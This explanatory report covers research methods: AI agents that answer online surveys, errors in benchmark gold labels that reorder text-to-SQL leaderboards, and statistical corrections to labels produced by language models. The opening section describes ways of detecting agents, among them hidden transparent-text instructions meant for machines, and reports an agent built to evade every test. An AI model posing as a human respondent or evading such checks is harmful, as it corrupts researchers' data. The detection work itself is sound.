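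Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tested 12 ways of detecting agents on 211 people who took the survey in person and on several AI agents, then kept the five that separated the two groups best. The most effective checked typing for signs such as unnatural speed or regularity. Others used reverse shibboleths, which are tasks that are easy for AI but hard for people, and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. They counted any respondent who failed at least one of the five as a possible agent.

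| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The difference between Prolific participants and the people tested in person could be due to chance. Some of the failures elsewhere may have come from people pasting in chatbot answers rather than from agents. Outside experts who didn't know the tests built six agents, all of which failed every time. Another agent, whose designer knew the tests, was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Falling prices could make such an agent profitable. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers keep changing their tests so that agents' designers can't prepare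 for them.

Prolific has developed a detector that looks for signs of automation while someone takes a survey. Its page *Authenticity checks* describes a trial with five agents, including one that its engineers had built to avoid detection. The detector flagged all 125 surveys that the agents completed and none of the 124 that people completed, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026).

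A larger study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, used this detector on 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The detector flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than language models. Prolific paid for the study, and Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify the results because Prolific has not let outside researchers examine the detector.

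Both studies found by far the most suspected automation on Mechanical Turk, which supplied the workers for many of the comparisons between people and models. Amazon stopped accepting new customers there at the end of July 2026. In the Prolific-funded study, the differences in human answer quality between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents or of people using chatbots. Platforms that recruit and manage their own participants charged more per answer but cost the least per answer of acceptable quality.

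## How wrong labels distort results and how a checked sample corrects them

A model's test score depends on errors in the gold labels as well as on the model's ability. Label errors can also distort estimates, such as the share of hostile posts on a platform. Researchers can often correct these estimates by having people check a random sample of the labels.

### When wrong gold labels change a ranking

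Suppose that a share *e* of a test's gold labels are wrong. A model gets a share *a* of the correctly labelled questions right, and on each mislabelled question it gives the same wrong answer as the gold label with probability *m*. Its measured accuracy is

(1 − e)a + em

If *m* is zero for every model, the errors lower all scores by the same proportion and the ranking stays the same. A perfect model would score 1 − *e*. The ranking can change when some models match the wrong gold labels more often than others. Suppose that 6% of the gold labels are wrong:

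| | Accuracy on correctly labelled questions | Chance of matching a wrong gold label | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 2% | 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.02 = 89.4% |
| Model B | 93% | 40% | 0.94 × 0.93 + 0.06 × 0.40 = 89.8% |

Model B scores higher because it repeats far more of the annotators' mistakes, even though it is less accurate on the correctly labelled questions. If the stronger model leads by Δa on the correctly labelled questions and the weaker one matches wrong labels more often by Δm, the weaker model scores higher once the error rate *e* exceeds Δa / (Δa + Δm). In this example, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.40, or 5%. If Model A led by only half a percentage point, the threshold would be 1.3%.

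A model may match wrong gold labels because it learned the annotators' mistakes, as some ImageNet models may have. The test may also have been in its training data, or the model may repeat a misconception held by the people who wrote the test.

### An audit of two database tests

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined two tests in which a model turns an English question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. Annotators wrote a gold query for each question, sometimes with a note of background knowledge. A program runs the gold query and the model's query, and marks the model right if both return the same result.

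The researchers looked for four types of error. The table gives an example of each and the share of faulty questions that had it. Some questions had more than one.

| Type of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question | The question excludes the boundary values and the query includes them | 29% | 49% |
| The query misreads the database | An event's budget is spread over several rows, which the query doesn't add up | 58% | 58% |
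| The background knowledge is wrong | The query includes kindergarten in a question about grades 1 to 12 | 11% | 12% |
| The question is ambiguous | The "doctor's diagnosis" could come from either of two tables | 30% | 24% |

An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 reviewed each question first. It wrote small queries to test parts of the gold query, ran them on the database and produced a report. One question was what percentage of the cards without a power value in a card game were in French. The gold query counted a card once for each language it appeared in, and returned 13%. The agent counted each card only once and found that 14,892 of 31,053, or 48%, had a French version.

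Two of the researchers independently checked every fault the agent reported, and all four discussed the cases where the two disagreed. They confirmed faults in 228 of the 274 questions it flagged in BIRD Mini-Dev and 70 of the 79 in Spider 2.0-Snow. They then looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases, and added errors from an earlier audit of BIRD. In total, 263 of 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and 76 of 121 in Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%) were faulty. The agent cost $0.44 per question on BIRD Mini-Dev and $1.11 on Spider 2.0-Snow.

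These rates include ambiguous questions, whose gold query may be one of several reasonable answers. The audit found one of the other three types of error in at least 37% of BIRD Mini-Dev questions and 48% of Spider 2.0-Snow questions. It probably missed some errors, since the agent overlooked 23 of the 161 that the earlier audit had found. The Spider figure covers only the questions with public gold queries, and the test's makers revised those queries after the audit.

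Corrections can introduce new errors. Spider's makers had already rewritten 71 of the 121 questions to make them clearer. The rewriting reduced the share of faulty questions only from 66.1% to 62.8% and added new errors to six questions.

### What happened to the BIRD ranking

To measure the effect on scores, Jin and colleagues drew 100 random questions from the 1,534 in BIRD's development set, which is also the source of Mini-Dev. They corrected 48 of them, rewriting 41 gold queries, 19 questions and 17 background notes. For six questions, they also changed the database so that a faulty query could no longer return the right result by luck. For example, one gold query sorted lap times as text, which ranks a 2-minute lap as slower than an 11-minute one. The mistake had not changed the result because no lap in the data was that long.

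They then ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. The average score rose from 62% to 70%, but four systems did worse. The table shows some of the largest changes:

| System | Original score | Original rank | Corrected score | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% | 1 | 71% | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% | 2 | 69% | 11 |
| GSR | 66% | 4 | 68% | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 64% | 6 | 81% | 1 (tied) |
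| CHESS | 62% | 7 (tied) | 81% | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% | 14 | 75% | 5 |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% | 15 (tied) | 52% | 16 |

CHESS was often right when the gold query was wrong. On 12 questions, correcting only the gold query changed CHESS's mark from wrong to right, and on 11 of them its original query already agreed with the corrected gold query. SFT CodeS-15B lost two marks because it had made the same mistake as the annotators and counted duplicates more than once. In the formula, CHESS had a low *m* and SFT CodeS-15B a higher one.

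The four systems built on models fine-tuned to write SQL gained only 2 points on average, compared with 10 for the other 12. The fine-tuned models may have learned the annotators' habits. The corrections may also have favoured OpenAI's models, because o3 helped to make the corrections and 10 of those 12 systems run on GPT-4o.

A sample of 100 questions is too small to rank the systems precisely. A score of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and seven systems scored between 68% and 70% on the corrected questions. GSR fell nine places even though its score rose, and two more correct answers would have moved it from 13th to a tie for eighth. The change at the top is better supported, since CHESS went from 11 points behind Contextual-SQL to 10 points ahead. But if one of the two systems was right and the other wrong on 30 of the corrected questions, that lead would be slightly less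 than two standard errors.

The researchers also compared whole rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking on the 100 original questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so taking a small sample largely preserved the order. The rankings on the original and corrected versions of the 100 questions had a correlation of only 0.32 (p = 0.23). With 16 systems, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is roughly −0.2 to 0.7. The corrections clearly changed the ranking, but a larger sample might show a moderately strong relationship between the two orders.

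The new ranking also depends on what the researchers corrected. Leaving the database unchanged made little difference (a correlation of 0.95 with the fully corrected version). When they corrected only the gold queries and left the questions unchanged, the correlation fell to 0.59. CHESS came first in every corrected version, while Contextual-SQL ranged from 7th to 13th.

On FrontierMath, by contrast, the ranking stayed similar after corrections to a much larger set of faulty problems. The formula suggests this is because FrontierMath answers are often very large numbers, so a model will almost never match a wrong gold label, whether it solves the problem correctly or makes its own mistake. *m* is then close to zero for every model, and the errors lower all the scores but rarely change the order. When wrong labels come from mistakes that both people and models easily make, such as forgetting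 a duplicate or misreading a column, *m* can differ widely between systems.

### Conclusions drawn from a model's labels

Social scientists often label thousands of texts to estimate how common something is, or to find out whether it is more common in one group than another. If a model's false positives outnumber its false negatives, the estimated share will be too high however many texts it labels. Systematic errors can also distort a comparison between groups, as with the TikTok comments on border control.

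Even highly accurate labels can distort results. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a study with labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from these labels should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but they contained it only 40% of the time.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often conclusions drawn from a model's labels differ from those drawn from human labels. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as judging whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They labelled the texts with 18 models, using at least five prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more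 right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

Each hypothesis was tested for a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05), first with the gold labels and then with each set of model labels. The model labels could produce a false positive, miss a real difference, or show a significant difference in the wrong direction. The overall error rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the gold labels.

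| Labels | False positives | Missed differences | Wrong direction | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was usually wrong. Only 2.7% of correctly detected differences had an estimated size within 10% of the size under the gold labels.

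Some of the 31% reflects ordinary variation between sets of labels rather than false conclusions. The researchers treated the result from the gold labels as the truth, but a p-value of 0.04 can easily become 0.06 with slightly different labels. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, where the rate approached 70%, and a second team of careful annotators would have reversed some of those results too. But the researchers removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, so models might do worse on complete datasets. The models tested are much weaker than current ones. Larger models made fewer errors, although going from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced Llama's error rate by only 5 points.

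A model's accuracy only roughly predicted whether conclusions drawn from its labels would be right. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 93% and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Agreement between human annotators did not predict the error rate, and passing Calderon and colleagues' test for replacing an annotator did not guarantee sound conclusions. These results suggest that a single accuracy target may not be enough, and Fang and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance how accurate the labels need to be for their analysis.

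Researchers can also get the result they want by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where the gold labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Using only the seven best models lowered that share to 70%. Where the gold labels did show a difference, some combination hid it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. A few misleading results should be expected with at least 90 combinations per task, but a reader who sees only the chosen combination can't tell how many others the researcher tried.

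Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt before the analysis and reporting every combination tried. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends labelling the same texts with several models, several prompts and repeated runs. If a conclusion changes between these sets of labels, it is fragile. Even if it stays the same, it may rest on errors that the models share.

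### Correcting a share

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine many model labels with a few trusted ones. The method makes no assumptions about how good the model is. For estimating a share, it has four steps:

1. The model labels a large random set of items.
2. People and the model both label a smaller random set from the same source.
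3. The researcher subtracts the human share from the model's share on the smaller set. This difference is called the rectifier, and it estimates how much the model overcounts.
4. The researcher subtracts the rectifier from the model's share on the large set.

Suppose a model labels 10,000 posts and marks 30% of them as hostile. People then check another 500 random posts that the model has also labelled. The model wrongly marks 40 of these as hostile (8%) and misses 10 hostile ones (2%). It therefore overcounts by 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 30% − 6% = 24%.

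The standard error of the corrected estimate is

√(σ²_diff / n + σ²_model / N)

Here *n* is the number of checked posts and *N* is the number that only the model labelled. The variance of the model's labels, σ²_model, is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. σ²_diff is the variance of the difference between the model's label and the human label. That difference is 1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The standard error is √(0.0964/500 + 0.21/10,000), or about 1.5 percentage points.

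If the model also marks 30% of the checked posts as hostile, the human labels alone give 24% as well. The standard error of that estimate is √(0.24 × 0.76 / 500), or about 1.9 percentage points.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels only | 30% | 0.5 points | 29.1% to 30.9% |
| 500 human labels only | 24% | 1.9 points | 20.3% to 27.7% |
| Both, with the correction | 24% | 1.5 points | 21.1% to 26.9% |

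The model's labels alone give the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong value. With the correction, the 500 human labels are as informative as about 850 would be on their own. At the earlier example's price of $0.48 for three crowd labels per post, the correction saves about $170. Checking more posts would help much more than having the model label more, which would make very little difference because the standard error would be 1.4 points even with an unlimited number.

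A researcher can also adjust how much weight to give the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every model label by a number λ, both in the large set and in the correction. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model's labels are biased. In this example the best value is about 0.67, which reduces the standard error to 1.3 points and gives the 500 human labels the precision of about 1,100 used alone.

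With a very large sample, the best λ never makes the estimate less precise than human labels alone, but with a small sample it can, because the researcher has to estimate λ from the same few checked items. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, the correction helps only if the correlation between model and human values is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of checked items. This minimum is 0.10 with 100 checked items and 0.20 with 27.

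A weak correlation brings little benefit even when it passes this limit. If the model labels an unlimited number of items, the best λ reduces the variance by the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.3 therefore reduces the variance by only 9%, while the correlation of 0.76 in the example would reduce it by 57%.

The same method can correct test scores. Suppose that experts re-mark both models' answers to 500 random questions from the test in which 6% of the gold labels are wrong, and that a model's answer to a mislabelled question is right whenever it differs from the gold label. On average, the correction would raise Model A's score from 89.4% to 95.2% and Model B's from 89.8% to 91.0%. The standard error of the corrected 4.2-point gap would be about 1.4 points, so 500 checks would usually be enough to rank the models correctly.

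### Correcting a comparison between groups

A comparison needs a correction for each text, because the model's errors may depend on who wrote it or what it is about. Egami and colleagues call their method design-based supervised learning. The researcher picks the texts for experts to label at random, and records the probability π that each text had of being picked. A statistical model then predicts the expert's label for every text from the language model's label and other information, such as the author's party. The researcher replaces each label with

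g + (R / π)(Y − g)

Here *g* is the predicted label, *Y* is the expert's label, and *R* is 1 if an expert labelled the text and 0 if not. Texts without an expert label keep the predicted label.

Suppose experts label 500 of 10,000 posts, so π is 0.05. If the prediction for one of these posts is 0.9 and the expert says it is not hostile, its value becomes 0.9 + 20 × (0 − 0.9) = −17.1. This value is meaningless as a label, but the correction is multiplied by 20 because the post represents 20 similar ones, most of which no expert has seen. The corrected values have the right average, so the researcher can use them in an ordinary regression. The method splits the texts into groups and predicts each group from the others, so that the expert labels used to correct a prediction were not also used to make it.

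Every text must have some chance of being checked, including those the model labelled confidently. Experts can check more of the difficult or unusual texts, as long as the researcher knows each text's chance of being checked and accounts for it.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. For 17 of them, the task was to estimate how common each category was, using 100 gold labels and the output of a language model called Flan-UL2. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error, in percentage points) for four of these:

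| Dataset | Accuracy of the model's labels | Model labels only | 100 gold labels only | Both, with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 36% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

On the misinformation data, confidence intervals computed from the model's labels contained the true value only 0.6% of the time, compared with 96% after the correction. The emotion estimates were better without the correction, because the model's false positives and false negatives for each emotion largely cancelled out. However, a researcher would have needed gold labels to know that the errors cancelled out, and the uncorrected intervals for emotion contained the true value only 67% of the time. Where the model's labels were poor, the corrected estimate was barely better than an estimate from the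 100 gold labels alone.

Baumann and colleagues were less positive about such corrections. When they mixed human and model labels without correcting for the model's errors, the false-positive rate was 30% to 38%. One correction reduced this to the intended 5% with 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially. But the corrections increased the false-negative rate (the share of real differences missed) by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels alone, the false-positive rate was about 10%. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall error rate was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

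Correction increases the number of missed differences partly because it accounts for uncertainty in the labels. Without correction, the analysis treats thousands of flawed labels as certain, so it detects more differences but also produces the false positives. It is more surprising that human labels alone did so well, since the corrections are supposed to add information. However, the gains Egami and colleagues measured were modest and depend on good model labels. Today's stronger models should make the corrections more useful, but neither study tested them.

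### If the checked labels are wrong

All of these corrections move the estimate towards the answer the human checkers would have reached by labelling everything. This improves the estimate only if the checkers' labels are right. Suppose the checkers in the hostile-posts example miss one hostile post in five and never wrongly call a post hostile. They find 24%, so the true share is 24% / 0.8, or 30%. The model's original estimate of 30% was correct, and the correction made it wrong. Checking more posts in the same way would only narrow the interval around 24%.

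Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated the effect of labelling errors in a dataset of 50,000 items, of which two annotators checked about 5,000. They ran three scenarios 1,000 times each, estimating a relationship whose true strength was 1. When they treated the annotators' combined label as correct, the estimates were much too low, and the 95% confidence interval never contained the true value. Combining the two labels did not solve the problem because both annotators tended to mislabel the same difficult items.

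The distortion was smaller when they only estimated how common the label was. False positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out in the simulation, so the average estimate was off by less than one percentage point. But the intervals were still too narrow and contained the true value 43% to 82% of the time, depending on the scenario.

Their remedy adds a second round of checking. An expert labels a random sample of the items the annotators checked. The researcher uses the expert's labels to correct the annotators' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's. The expert can label a larger share of the items on which the annotators disagreed, but also has to label some on which they agreed.

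With this method, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time in all three scenarios. In the two easier scenarios, where the expert reviewed a quarter of the checked items, the typical error was 10% and 17% lower than when using only the expert's and the model's labels. In the hardest scenario, the expert reviewed only a tenth of the checked items and the annotators were less reliable. The annotators' labels added almost nothing there, so a team in that position would do better to spend its money on more expert reviews.

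Chew and Williams also tried the method on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labelled for personal attacks. It again removed nearly all the bias. There was no independent record of which comments were attacks, so they treated the combined labels of a separate group of crowd workers as correct. A misunderstanding shared by both groups would therefore have gone unnoticed.

The second round can't correct the expert's own mistakes. If the expert misapplies the definition of a personal attack, the final estimate will have the same bias. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) proposes a method that uses several fallible human labels for each item instead of perfect ones. The method relies on assumptions about the annotators' errors. Researchers can look for evidence against these assumptions, but they can't design the study to guarantee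 that they hold.
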